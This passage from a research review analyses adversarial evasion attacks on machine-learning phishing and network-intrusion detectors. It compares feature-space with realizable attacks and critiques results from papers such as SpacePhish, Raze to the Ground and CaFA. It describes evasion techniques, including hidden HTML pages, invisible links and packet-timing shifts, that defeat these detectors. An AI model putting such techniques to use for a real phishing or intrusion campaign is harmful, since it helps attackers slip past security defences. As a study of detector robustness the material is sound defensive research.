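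That random forest caught only 56% of the pages before the attack, so shortening the address made them easier to detect. On Zenodo, the same change raised detection to 100% for all three address-only detectors. One of the 35 address features flags addresses from well-known link-shortening services as suspicious. Shortening the address improves the length score but triggers this other warning, a clear example of a side-effect feature. The attack also relies on the detector not following the short link to the original address.

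### Where changing the page worked better

The informed website attack and the preprocessing attack assume similar knowledge of the detector, so they give the closest comparison between altering a real page and altering a vector. The website attack did at least as well in five of the 18 pairs formed by the table's six detectors and the three variants of each attack. The largest difference was for the CNN on Zenodo, which caught 83% of the altered pages but 99% of the altered vectors.

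*SpacePhish* attributes such mismatches to inaccurate predictions. To design the preprocessing attack, the researchers predicted by hand how a short link would change the rest of the vector, in effect predicting the side-effect features. They expected 11 of the 31 affected features to become more suspicious, partly because the page's own images and files would appear to come from a different domain. The CNN rated the predicted vectors slightly more suspicious than the original pages, but it rated the real altered pages less suspicious.

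The same predictions erred in the opposite direction for the random forest on Zenodo. The random forest caught only 21% of the vectors but 94% of the real pages. It did better than the CNN against the real pages, although a reader with only the vector results would have thought the CNN safe and the random forest badly broken.

The point of entry made little difference when attackers changed features that the model largely ignored. When attacks on Zenodo targeted only the HTML, the CNN and the random forest with all features still caught 90% to 94% of the pages, even if the attacker could write directly to the model's input. *SpacePhish* explains that HTML features mattered little to these models.

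The low-effort HTML attack also did surprisingly well against the HTML-only CNN on DeltaPhish. Adding 50 invisible links cut detection from 79% to 35%, while the preprocessing attack cut it only to 69%. The informed attacker, who stopped adding links once one ratio reached its threshold, raised detection to 86%. Knowing one feature's threshold evidently did little to help predict how the whole model would respond.

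The cheap and informed attacks are supposed to make identical changes to the address, but on DeltaPhish, logistic regression with all features caught 47% of pages under one attack and 73% under the other. Differences smaller than this 26-point gap may therefore be noise.

### The combined attack that cut detection to zero

Yuan and colleagues also tested 37 new changes to the HTML, six to the address and 66 combinations. In their best-known result, altering the website and the preprocessing together cut detection from 95% to 0%. This assumes the attacker controls the phishing page and also has write access to the detector's preprocessing.

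The 95% figure is for the random forest that used only HTML features on DeltaPhish. The attack added a large hidden page to the website and a long passage of visible text during preprocessing. Detection fell to 0% for the random forest and logistic regression, and to 3% for the CNN.

However, Yuan and colleagues report the same results for the hidden page alone (0, 0 and 3%), so adding inside access to the website change had no measurable effect in this case. This doesn't fit their explanation that such combinations are strong because they use both the problem space and the feature space.

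The hidden page also worked against detectors that used every feature. On DeltaPhish it cut detection from 95% to 4% for the random forest, from 95% to 22% for the CNN and from 86% to 17% for logistic regression. Changing the HTML features directly at the model's input cut detection to 1% or below for all three. A single change that any phisher can make therefore caused most of the drop in detection that an attacker with access to the inside of the detector could cause.

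Combining the changes did help against another group of detectors. Yuan and colleagues tested eight HTML-only detectors from the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) on ten phishing pages supplied by the organisers. The hidden page cut the average confidence of two detectors from about 0.9 to 0.02 but had no useful effect on four others. Combining it with form removal lowered the confidence of all eight. A phishing page needs its form to collect passwords, so a real attacker would have to hide the form from the detector while still showing it to the victim. That might justify assuming inside access, although a drop in average confidence doesn't measure how many pages evaded detection.

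The hidden page was also the best of many attempts. Yuan and colleagues report separate results for ten invisible HTML changes on DeltaPhish. Against the random forest with all features, only two of the ten brought detection below 86%, and two raised it to 100%. Detection averaged 81% across all ten. A phisher who picked one change at random would usually have gained little.

The most effective change also varied between detectors. Encoding the entire page raised detection to 100% for all three HTML-only models on DeltaPhish. On Zenodo, combining the same change with a minor edit to line breaks reduced the HTML-only models' detection rate to 0%. One possible reason is that encoding hides most of the page from the feature computation, leaving default values that resemble phishing pages in DeltaPhish and legitimate pages in Zenodo.

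### The same features under an optimised attack

An attacker who can query the detector can find out which changes work. The attack in *Raze to the Ground* reads the detector's confidence score after each query and keeps only the HTML changes that lower it. The paper tests this attack on the DeltaPhish dataset against the same three types of model, using either the HTML features from *SpacePhish* or all of its features.

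It has 16 kinds of change available, 14 of them new, which together target all 22 HTML features. Eleven of these have no further effect after the first use, so the attack tries each once. The other five, such as adding more links, can be repeated. In each of five rounds, the attack tries all five and keeps the best result if it improves on the current page. The maximum number of queries is therefore

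$$11 + 5 \times 5 = 36,$$

and about 30 were enough in practice.

The researchers also reran the two HTML-only website attacks from *SpacePhish*. They used the same 1% false-alarm threshold as for their own attack and again attacked 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught.

| Detector on DeltaPhish | No attack | Cheap HTML attack | Informed HTML attack | Optimised HTML attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
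| CNN, HTML features | 81% | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| CNN, all features | 94% | 93% | 90% | 0% |
| Random forest, HTML features | 95% | 90% | 79% | 0% |
| Random forest, all features | 97% | 96% | 90% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, HTML features | 72% | 51% | 53% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, all features | 86% | 77% | 72% | 0% |

The rerun confirms that the original attacks were usually weak. Detection under the low-effort attack ranged from 33% to 96%, and the attack barely affected the two random forests. The rerun also reproduces the odd result for the HTML-only CNN, against which the low-effort attack worked much better than the informed one.

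The optimised attack reduced detection to 0 for all six detectors, even though it had to produce a real page and could not change the address. The need for a real page therefore cannot explain the small effects in *SpacePhish*. The original attacks were weak because they made few changes, with no way to test which ones worked.

*Raze to the Ground* added new kinds of change and feedback at the same time as optimisation, so it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from optimisation itself. The new changes clearly mattered, since all 11 single-use changes were new and they accounted for the large drop in detection over the first 11 queries. The hidden page tested by Yuan and colleagues also shows that one well-chosen change can sharply reduce detection without any queries.

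The amount of change mattered too. In the MLSEC test, adding 50 invisible links to one page lowered two detectors' confidence from 0.90 to 0.43, and adding 280 lowered it below 0.2. An attack that used queries only to tune the original *SpacePhish* changes would help to separate the two explanations, as would one that applied all 16 changes blindly, but *Raze to the Ground* includes neither experiment.

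An attacker's access also includes any feedback from the detector. The attacker in *SpacePhish* sends links to strangers without knowing which detector protects them, so can't see its score. *Raze to the Ground* responds that attackers can query some detectors through online services or practise on a substitute model, although it doesn't test the substitute. For a phisher with neither option, the modest results of the low-effort attacks may be more realistic, though a lucky guess could do much better.

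How misleading the feature-space result appears depends on the page attack used for comparison. For the random forest with all features on DeltaPhish, with changes limited to the HTML, altering the model's input directly cut detection to 0. The low-effort website attack in the original experiment left detection at 92%, which suggests that the feature-space result vastly overstated the danger. The optimised website attack, tested in a separate study, also cut detection to 0, which suggests no overstatement. The two studies used different data splits and detection thresholds, but those differences are unlikely to account for a gap of this size.

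The zeros may not carry over to other detectors. *Raze to the Ground* describes its attacker as knowing nothing about the target's features, but its researchers studied how *SpacePhish* computes each HTML feature and designed changes to defeat all of them. Some changes hide a suspicious property in the source code and restore it with a script when the page loads, so a detector that ran the scripts before computing its features could see the property. The researchers left tests against commercial detectors for future work. They argue that their changes preserve the page's appearance and function by design, but they don't report a browser test. Neither they nor the *SpacePhish* team attacked detectors that judge a page by how it looks, which hidden links and recoded HTML might not affect.

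## Network-flow attacks checked against the rules of traffic

Rebuilding a network attack is harder than rebuilding a phishing page because it requires machines to send the traffic and a target to receive it, so many studies of intrusion detectors stop at the feature vector. Some researchers have checked the altered vectors against rules that all real traffic obeys. In one such check, up to 80.3% of the vectors broke a rule, but this is the share of invalid vectors, not the drop in attack success. A few other studies have worked with packets, though the most recent gives no feature-space rate to compare with its packet-level rate.

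### The rules that bind flow features

A flow is a group of packets that share the same protocol and the same pair of addresses and ports. An extraction program reads recorded packets, sorts them into flows and computes statistics for each flow, and the detector sees only those statistics. Because they all describe the same packets, they constrain one another. For any flow,

$$\text{smallest packet} \le \text{mean packet size} \le \text{largest packet}, \qquad \text{total bytes} = \text{packets} \times \text{mean packet size}.$$

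Categorical features must follow rules too. Detectors usually store the protocol as three features, one each for TCP, UDP and ICMP, and exactly one of them must equal 1. The protocol also limits the service. For example, one of the studies below uses a rule that SSH (remote login) requires TCP. The table shows an invented flow and an altered vector that breaks several rules.

| Feature | Original flow | Altered vector | Problem |
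|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 1 | 1 | |
| UDP | 0 | 1 | The flow has two protocols |
| Service | SSH | SSH | SSH does not belong with UDP |
| Packets | 10 | 9.6 | Packets come in whole numbers |
| Mean packet size | 100 | 450 | The mean exceeds the largest packet |
| Largest packet | 400 | 400 | |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.6 packets of 450 bytes make 4,320 |

There is no agreed list of rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review of the field, gives three as a minimum: binary features must be 0 or 1, numbers must stay within their allowed range, and only one category may be active at a time. These rules would catch the double protocol in the table but miss the impossible mean, because 450 and 400 are both ordinary packet sizes.

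### Why attacks designed for images break them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest image attacks, moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction favours the wanted label $t$:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, t)\right),$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss for that label and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. Suppose all features lie between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. A TCP flow's protocol features might go from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which describes no protocol at all. Rounding repairs this, and for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5 it undoes every change to a binary feature. It does nothing for the relations between continuous features. FGSM can raise the mean packet size and lower the maximum in the same step, and nothing in the formula stops them from crossing.

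Four other image attacks recur in this literature. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the shortest way across the classifier's decision boundary, and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) uses optimisation to keep the total change small. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only the few features that most affect the classification, so it has fewer opportunities to break a rule than an attack that changes every feature.

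*A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*, a 2020 conference paper, checked the output of such algorithms for consistency and found "a large proportion of invalid examples" that were unlikely to lead to real attacks. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a broader evaluation that ran all five attacks on three datasets. To count as valid, a vector had to respect allowed ranges, the logic of binary and categorical features, and meaningful relations between features. Checking the relations takes the most work, since somebody has to write them out for each new set of features. Zhang and colleagues also describe how to avoid some violations by treating certain features as dependent and recalculating them whenever the features they depend on change.

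### How many altered vectors were valid

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the problem. They altered only the malicious traffic in NSL-KDD, an old benchmark that Zhang and colleagues consider unrepresentative of modern networks, and did not build packets. Their main target was a neural network with three hidden layers (a multi-layer perceptron). They attacked it with the five methods above, plus projected gradient descent (PGD), which is closely related to BIM, and a method that needs no gradients.

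Grini and colleagues then filtered the results. The published filter, which covers TCP flows, converts binary features to whole numbers and keeps a vector only if the other protocols are off and TCP allows both the service and the connection flag. For the worst attack, 80.3% of the vectors failed, while C&W had the lowest share of failures. They judged JSMA the most practical attack because it changes few features, and considered PGD, FGSM and BIM poorly suited to network data because they change every feature.

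The 80.3% is a maximum for the perceptron, and results were worse for other models. When the researchers ran PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool against a convolutional network, none of the resulting vectors was valid. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that complex models resist constrained attacks better, because all four attacks ignored the traffic rules while searching. The network's gradients led the attacks to invalid vectors, but valid evading vectors may have existed elsewhere.

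Grini and colleagues emphasise numerical dependencies between features such as durations, packet counts and byte counts, but their published filtering procedure tests no relation between continuous features. A stricter filter would probably have rejected more examples. The existing filter could also wrongly reject some examples, because the researchers derived its rules partly from observed data, and a combination that never occurs in NSL-KDD may still be legal.

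### Why the invalid share is not a fall in success

Suppose an attack alters 1,000 malicious flows, 803 of the resulting vectors are invalid, and the detector labels 600 of the 1,000 vectors as benign. The attack's feature-space success rate is 60%. Its success rate after filtering out invalid vectors depends on how many of those 600 are valid.

| Where the 600 evading vectors fall | Valid and evading | Share of valid vectors | Share of all vectors |
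|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 118 | 60% | 11.8% |
| All among the invalid ones | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| As many as possible among the valid ones | 197 | 100% | 19.7% |

The invalid share caps the last column at 19.7% but does not limit the middle one. The cap applies only to an attack that ignored the rules, since an attacker whose vector fails the check can look for another or repair it. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports an attack that obeyed its rules throughout and reached 100% success on most of the inputs it tried. In the protocol-aware audit described earlier, repairing vectors lowered two attacks' success rates by only 12 to 16 percentage points.

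Grini and colleagues do report results before and after filtering in an experiment that tested the vectors made against the perceptron on seven other models. They call their measure "severity", and the table gives the average of their published values over the seven models.

| Attack | Average severity before filtering | Average severity after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.3% | 1.4% |
| BIM | 46.1% | 1.4% |
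| DeepFool | 35.2% | 1.3% |
| JSMA | 31.9% | 17.2% |
| FGSM | 29.6% | 1.3% |
| C&W | 24.6% | 15.6% |

The ranking of the attacks changes much as it did for the phishing models. PGD and BIM look the most dangerous before filtering but have almost no effect afterwards, while C&W rises from last to second.

The researchers do not define severity or its denominator. For JSMA against a nearest-neighbour classifier, severity rose from 35.39% to 44.13% after filtering. If severity were the share of all generated vectors that fooled the classifier, discarding some of them could not have raised it. Either the researchers divided by only the surviving vectors, in which case the right-hand column is the success rate among valid examples, or the conversion to whole numbers altered some vectors enough to fool the classifier.

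PGD's valid vectors seem to have evaded less often than its invalid ones on either reading. At least 19.7% of the vectors made against the perceptron were valid. If valid and invalid vectors had evaded equally often, PGD's success rate after filtering would have been at least 46.3% × 0.197, or about 9%, even with all the original vectors in the denominator. The reported average is 1.4%.

The tiny figures are somewhat suspect, though, because DeepFool, PGD and BIM have exactly the same severity after filtering on four models: 1.70% on the support vector machine, 2.35% on the decision tree, 4.27% on the random forest and 0.85% on the nearest-neighbour classifier. The three attacks move vectors by different amounts, so they shouldn't tie four times. Perhaps very few vectors survived, or the survivors barely differed from the original flows and the figures mostly reflect errors that the models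 make anyway. The paper's conclusion states that validity constraints often amplify an attack's impact, but severity fell in 41 of the 42 published combinations of model and attack.

### Attacks that alter the traffic

An attack that changes the packets themselves doesn't need a validity filter, because the extraction program recomputes the features and the arithmetic relations between them hold automatically. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reviews several attacks of this kind. Han and colleagues (2021) change the gaps between malicious packets and add extra packets, assuming an attacker who knows how the detector computes its features but not which model it uses. Such an attacker can compute the features of any candidate traffic in advance, including the side effects of each change. Tan and colleagues, whose attack alters only outbound packets, report at least 64.2% evasion on most of the classifiers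 they tested.

TANTRA (2022) changes only the delays between packets, so that an attack's timing resembles that of ordinary traffic on the target network. It reports the highest evasion rate in the review, an average of 99.99% for eight attacks against three detectors. A feature-space attack on the same samples could exceed that by at most 0.01 percentage points, so its result could barely overstate realizable success.

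All three detectors in that test were anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. An attack that copies normal timing is well suited to evading them, but it might do less well against a classifier trained on examples of attacks.

### A timing attack on recorded traffic

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* introduces the Phantom State Attack, which also changes only packet timing. Many detectors for industrial networks divide time into fixed windows and compute features for each flow in each window. A packet that arrives slightly earlier or later can land in a neighbouring window and change the features of both windows. The attacker never queries the detector and needs no recording of normal traffic.

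The researchers worked from the raw packet recordings behind two public datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense, and did not transmit any traffic. They shifted the timestamps of packets in malicious flows, reassigned the packets to two-second windows and recomputed five features: packet count, total bytes, duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. They tested a random forest, a multi-layer perceptron and XGBoost on 14 categories of attack traffic, with five random splits each. The success rate is the share of initially detected attack windows that escape detection after the timestamps are shifted. The table gives the rates for eight of the categories at the largest permitted shift, one second.

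| Attack traffic | Random forest | Perceptron | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, denial of service | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| DataSense, malware | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| DataSense, denial of service | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |

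No single realizable success rate could summarise these results, because the same change against the same detectors succeeds almost always or almost never, depending on how the malicious traffic was originally spaced.

The high rates at the bottom of the table are also the hardest to interpret. The denial-of-service traffic in DataSense is slow and sparse, so moving a packet or two can leave a window empty. An empty window produces no features and no alarm, and one version of the success rate counts it as an evasion. The researchers recognise the problem and say they report a second rate restricted to windows that still contain packets, but the results table gives only one rate per model and category, without a label showing which version it is.

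Packets from an emptied window move to neighboring windows, where the detector may still flag them. Suppose an attack spans five windows, all originally detected. After the timing changes, two windows are empty, the detector misses one, and it flags the other two. Counting the empty windows as evasions gives a success rate of 3/5, or 60%, but the operator still receives two alarms about the same attack. The success rate per attack could therefore be far lower than the rate per window.

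Timing changes can also make an attack detectable. The researchers ran four more checks for manipulated timing on the backdoor traffic. With shifts of at most a tenth of a second, 83.6% of the attacked traffic passed all four, but with shifts of up to a second, only 34.0% did. If passing these checks were independent of fooling the random forest, only about 8% of the windows (22.5% × 34.0%) would do both at the largest shift.

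The paper reports no test of whether the attacks still work. They plausibly do, because packet contents and order stay the same. But the victim's side of each conversation comes from the original recording, and a live server might have answered differently or closed the connection. The paper also describes a weaker attacker who can delay packets but never send them early, and another who guesses the detector's window length wrongly, but it gives no results for either.

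### When a validity check rejects real packets

The Phantom State experiment incidentally tested validity checking by measuring how often the attacked windows broke basic arithmetic relations between packet count, duration and gaps. Direct edits to features broke these relations in roughly 44% to 67% of windows. The timing attack broke them in 2.6% to 15.1% of windows for backdoor traffic and in 7.5% to 47.7% for ransomware, depending on the size of the shift. In several DataSense categories, its rate approached or exceeded that of the direct edits.

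That should be impossible if the check works as intended. The timing attack's features come from actual lists of timestamped packets, so a list of packets with those features must exist. The researchers attribute the DataSense violations to edge cases in windows with few packets, which means the check rejects some vectors that real packets can produce. Running it on unaltered traffic would have shown how often this happens.

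A high share of vectors marked invalid can overstate how many are impossible. The risk is smaller for a rule such as "one protocol per flow", which follows from the definition of a flow, than for a numerical check applied to windows of two or three packets.

### Do feature-space rates systematically overestimate?

The claim in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* that feature-space success rates "systematically overestimate" realizable ones comes from its review of earlier work and is not one of its findings. The formal account does not establish this claim.

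The paper's one relevant comparison is with a second attack, which edits the five features directly and queries the detector after each change. On the backdoor traffic, this attack had a "substantially higher" success rate than the timing attack at any shift. This fits the claim, but the size of the gap is unknown because the paper gives no success rate for the feature-editing attack. That attack was also tested only against the random forest, with a single random split.

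The two attacks differ in more than realizability. The feature-editing attack used 29,120 queries on the backdoor traffic, while the timing attack used none. The feature-editing attack could also change the byte totals directly, whereas the timing attack could only move existing packets between windows. A realizable attack with feedback from the detector might have closed much of the gap, as with the website attacks on phishing detectors. A cleaner test would let both attackers query the detector and restrict the feature edits to changes that retiming can cause. Any remaining gap would then come from having to move real packets.

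TANTRA's result suggests the opposite. Neither case compares feature-space and realizable success rates on the same flows, so the evidence does not yet support the word "systematically" for network traffic.

### Feature-level results in recent studies

New studies still edit flow features, but they choose those features more carefully. Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *NetDiffuser*, select features that are relatively independent of the others, so that changing them disturbs fewer relations, and use a generative model to keep the changes looking natural. They report success rates up to 29.93% higher than those of FGSM, PGD and a related attack. This compares feature-space attacks with one another, so it doesn't measure how much success would survive in packets. Independent features are also hard to find among flow statistics. Kumar and colleagues give the mean gap between packets sent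 in one direction as an example of a feature that an attacker might adjust, but that mean multiplied by the number of gaps has to equal the time between the first and last of those packets.

Other researchers state that their results do not show whether their attacks would work on real traffic. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, one attack moves flows toward the average benign connection and is allowed to change 23 of the detector's 29 features. When it moves flows a fifth of the way to that average, XGBoost catches only 45% of them, while RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, catches about 94%.

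These results don't bound the detectors' robustness in either direction, although the researchers call them "an upper bound on adversarial robustness". That label seems to be the wrong way round, because if real attackers can't achieve some of the changes, the detectors are more robust than the experiment suggests, and the measured robustness is a lower bound. But it is a lower bound only if no permitted attack does better, and a better one was available. XGBoost recovered when the flows moved further, with its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rising from 0.62 at a fifth of the way to 0.82 at two fifths. An attacker who chose the best distance for each flow would do at least as well as one who used a single distance for all of them.

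The researchers nevertheless recommend RoBERTa to operators who worry about an adaptive attacker who can manipulate flow features. That is reasonable if the attacker can change the features directly, but the phishing results are a reason for caution if the attacker can only send packets. In those results, the models ranked differently on real pages than on feature vectors.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) enforce no protocol rules and let their evasion attack change every feature. They describe the result as "model-space vulnerability" and say it does not show that the traffic is realizable. Their evasion rate is the share of correctly classified rows whose predicted label changes. It isn't limited to malicious traffic, so it may include benign flows that the attack turned into false alarms.

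Their most useful addition is a control that, for each attack, applied random noise with the same limit on how far any feature could move. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from infected household devices, the attack changed XGBoost's prediction for 64.7% of rows at the largest limit, and noise alone changed it for 26.1%. On another dataset, CIC-IDS2017, the attack's lead over noise against TabICL, a model that classifies new rows by comparing them with labelled examples, shrank from 35.1 percentage points at the smallest limit to 0.6 at the largest. The control shows how much of the attack's effect comes from optimisation, but not whether the altered flows are possible, because the noise ignores the rules of traffic just as the attack does. Noise that respected those rules would be a natural next control.

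## Intrusion and phishing data where constraints barely lowered success

A group at Pennsylvania State University reached apparently contradictory conclusions about whether domain constraints make detectors robust. In 2020 it reported an attack that obeyed protocol rules and still succeeded more than 95% of the time, and concluded that constraints did not seem to make detectors robust. A year later it concluded that constrained domains are more robust, because enforcing constraints had restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy. The two experiments applied constraints at different stages of the attack, which probably explains much of the disagreement, but they also used different features, constraints and measures.

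### An attack that keeps to protocol rules

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* used two intrusion datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. It treated the protocol as the feature that limits all the others, and learned from the training data which features can accompany each protocol. A combination was allowed if it appeared in even one training flow. On NSL-KDD, this left 112 of the detector's 123 inputs available to TCP flows, 29 to ICMP flows and 27 to UDP flows.

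Their attack adapts JSMA, an attack on image classifiers. At each step it picks the most promising feature and moves it in whichever direction helps. If the change doesn't match the protocol, the attack fixes the mismatch in the same step. In the researchers' example, a UDP flow uses TFTP, a simple file-transfer service, and the attack changes the service to FTP. FTP needs TCP, so the attack also switches the protocol and sets to zero every feature that TCP doesn't allow.

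The attacker has full access to the detector and wants malicious flows labelled benign. For one NSL-KDD detector, the researchers used 11,272 test flows, of which 4,856 were benign and 6,416 were malicious. The detector was weak even without an attack, missing 2,532 of the malicious flows (39%). The researchers attacked the remaining 3,884, and nearly all of these attacks succeeded, with changes to about four inputs on average.

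The researchers ran the same attack on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs, where no such rules apply, and it succeeded about as often. This is a poor control, because the image classifiers had a different architecture and many more inputs. A better control would have attacked the same network traffic detectors without the rules. Even that could not have shown a large effect, because removing the constraints from an attack that already succeeds more than 95% of the time can add at most five percentage points.

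The constraints barely lowered success partly because they ruled out few changes. TCP flows can use almost every feature, and the attack can turn other flows into TCP flows. The constraints also don't relate numerical features to one another. For example, NSL-KDD records the share of recent connections that went to the same service and the share that went to different services. The researchers cite this pair as an example of features that are inverses or derivatives of one another, but their attack could still raise one without lowering the other.

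### Why a few editable features can suffice

One objection to the 95% figure is that some features define the attack itself, so changing them would leave a harmless flow. The researchers froze random sets of NSL-KDD's 41 original features rather than deciding which ones define an attack. They then attacked 317 malicious flows that the detector had classified correctly and with high confidence, trying up to 1,500 random sets of each size and producing 17.7 million altered vectors. Success began to fall sharply when the attacker could change only about 12 features, and it was slightly below 50% with five.

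Even that figure may be slightly too high, because some of the successful vectors may have more than five changes. As published, the step that fixes protocol mismatches can switch the protocol and reset other features without checking whether they are frozen.

Success was probably this high because a few features in this dataset are very lopsided. The attack repeatedly set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised a count of operations on access-control files. Flows with either trait were overwhelmingly benign in the data, so a detector could learn to treat either one as strong evidence that a flow is harmless. The researchers also built universal changes, which apply the same edits to every flow. Changing three features was sometimes enough to make a detector misclassify more than 80% of the test flows.

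An average over random sets can hide large differences between them. Suppose that five of the 41 features were each sufficient for evasion and the other 36 were useless. The chance that a random set of five contains at least one useful feature would be

$$1 - \binom{36}{5} \Big/ \binom{41}{5} \approx 49.7\%.$$

For a set of 12, it would be about 84%. This crude model fits the reported pattern well, although others might too. If it is roughly right, attackers succeed almost every time when they control at least one of the useful features, and almost never otherwise. The 50% average then describes neither case, and what matters most is which features an attacker can edit in practice.

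### Rules learned from data and applied afterwards

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues learned much more detailed rules in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021). They used NSL-KDD again, cut to 11 features, and a phishing dataset of about 10,000 pages, cut to 10. They had to cut features because the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

Their method, Valiant's algorithm, starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real sample breaks. In the version they used, a rule names one value for each feature and requires a sample to match at least one of them. With two protocols and two services, there are four candidates:

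- TCP or SSH
- TCP or NTP
- UDP or SSH
- UDP or NTP

Suppose the data contain only SSH over TCP and NTP (a clock service) over UDP. The SSH flow breaks the rule "UDP or NTP" and the NTP flow breaks "TCP or SSH", so the algorithm deletes both rules. The two remaining rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, the combinations that never appeared in the data.

The researchers first grouped the values of continuous features into ranges. They learned 5,330 rules for traffic and 1,995 for phishing pages. To check whether the rules were too strict, they relearned them from the training data alone and tested them on unseen real samples. Only 1.7% of the traffic samples and 0.45% of the phishing samples broke a rule.

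Altered vectors broke the rules far more often. The researchers attacked their detectors with PGD, which moved every continuous feature by a hundredth of its scaled range at each step without applying the learned rules. After ten steps, about 60% of the vectors were invalid. The highest share was 82%, close to the worst result Grini and colleagues found with a simpler filter.

Sheatsley and colleagues then tried to repair the invalid vectors with DPLL, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of logical rules. It could change only the 20% of features that satisfied the fewest rules, about two features in either dataset. DPLL doesn't check how the detector will classify the repaired vector, so a repair can undo the change that let the vector evade detection.

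This procedure restored 34% of the phishing detector's accuracy in the most favourable case. That figure includes both the repaired vectors that the detector caught and the vectors that remained invalid, which Sheatsley and colleagues counted as correctly classified. When PGD had taken only a few steps, DPLL could repair most vectors, but the detector caught many of them. After more steps, DPLL failed more often and could not repair about 40% of the phishing vectors within the limit.

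Counting these failures as correct classifications makes sense if the defender checks incoming vectors against the rules. It is a weaker measure of whether the attacker could have evaded the classifier, because a failed repair shows only that changing those two features of PGD's output cannot produce a valid vector.

### Filtering, repairing and searching

In a hypothetical example, a detector flags any flow that scores above 0, and an SSH flow over TCP scores +1.0. An attack that ignores the rules changes the service to NTP, which lowers the score to −0.2. NTP over TCP is invalid under the learned rules above, so the result depends on how the researchers handle the violation.

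With the same flow, rules and detector, an attack's success can depend on how it handles the constraints. A filter discards the invalid vector and records a failure. A repair might switch the protocol to UDP, but if that raises the score from −0.2 to +0.2, the detector flags the repaired flow. An attack that searches within the rules would reject NTP because of the +0.2 score and try another change, perhaps to the byte counts, that brings the score to −0.1 and evades detection.

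The 2020 attack applied its rules during the search, while the 2021 experiment repaired PGD's output afterwards. This difference could explain why the reported result was high success for the first and a gain in robustness for the second, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

| | *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* | Sheatsley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | NSL-KDD (41 features) and UNSW-NB15 (48) | NSL-KDD (11 features) and phishing pages (10) |
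| Rules | Which features each protocol permits | Thousands of learned rules that can involve any feature |
| Use of the rules | At every step of the attack | After PGD has finished |
| Limit on changes | Number of features | Size of the change to each continuous feature |
| Goal | A benign label for a malicious flow | Any wrong label |
| Samples counted | Malicious flows that the detector had not already labelled benign | The whole test set |
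| Main result | Success above 95% | Up to 34% of accuracy restored |

The difference in features especially complicates the comparison. The 11 traffic features from 2021 include neither the protocol nor the service, so that experiment could not have applied the 2020 rules. They also omit the file-operation count, so the two changes the 2020 attack used most were unavailable regardless of the rules. The measures also differ, because the 2021 accuracy figure includes false alarms that the attack caused on benign traffic.

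Searching within the rules doesn't always work, either. In preliminary tests reported in 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the learned rules at every step, and the attack sometimes got stuck. They describe the valid vectors as forming "archipelagos", with each input confined to a small region. In the example above, SSH over TCP and NTP over UDP are both valid, but getting from one to the other takes two changes, and either change alone breaks a rule. A search that requires the input to be valid after each individual change can't get from one to the other. The 2020 attack could because it changed the service and the protocol together.

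The choice of attack affected validity even without such a search. Sheatsley and colleagues designed another attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its vectors were invalid before any repair, and DPLL could fix nearly all of those. The 82% therefore reflects the use of PGD as much as the domain.

### The phishing result retested

A fair test of this explanation would keep the dataset and rules fixed and vary the attack. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) came close. It used the same ten-feature phishing dataset, learned rules with the same algorithm and attacked a neural network that was 94.7% accurate.

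CaFA modifies PGD by scaling each step to the feature's range, moving categorical features between whole categories and rounding integers. It limits the change in each ordered feature to a thirtieth of its range, and can freeze the features that contribute least to evasion. A solver then repairs any remaining violations of the learned rules. It may change up to half of the features, but it searches for the smallest number of changes that satisfies the rules.

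The table gives the share of test samples that were both valid and misclassified.

| Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| PGD as used in 2021, reimplemented | 2.8% | 32.4% |
| PGD, retuned | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 87.6% |

Under the same kind of rules, valid success ranges from 32.4% to 87.6%. In the last row, the rules can't have lowered success by more than 12.4 percentage points, since success can't exceed 100%. A reader who saw only the first row would think the rules protected the detector rather well.

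Ben-Tov and colleagues credit CaFA's better handling of mixed feature types and its smaller repairs. I think this is mostly right, but the comparison with the 2021 attack is loose. They grouped continuous values with a different algorithm and attacked a much larger network. Without the original code, they had to write their own version of the 2021 attack, which reached 32.4%; they list the published result as 60%. That gap of nearly 28 points suggests that implementation details matter a good deal.

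They list the published result as 60% of PGD vectors valid after repair and 60% both valid and misclassified. If these figures are right, the detector misclassified every vector that DPLL repaired, and all of its remaining accuracy came from vectors that DPLL failed to repair.

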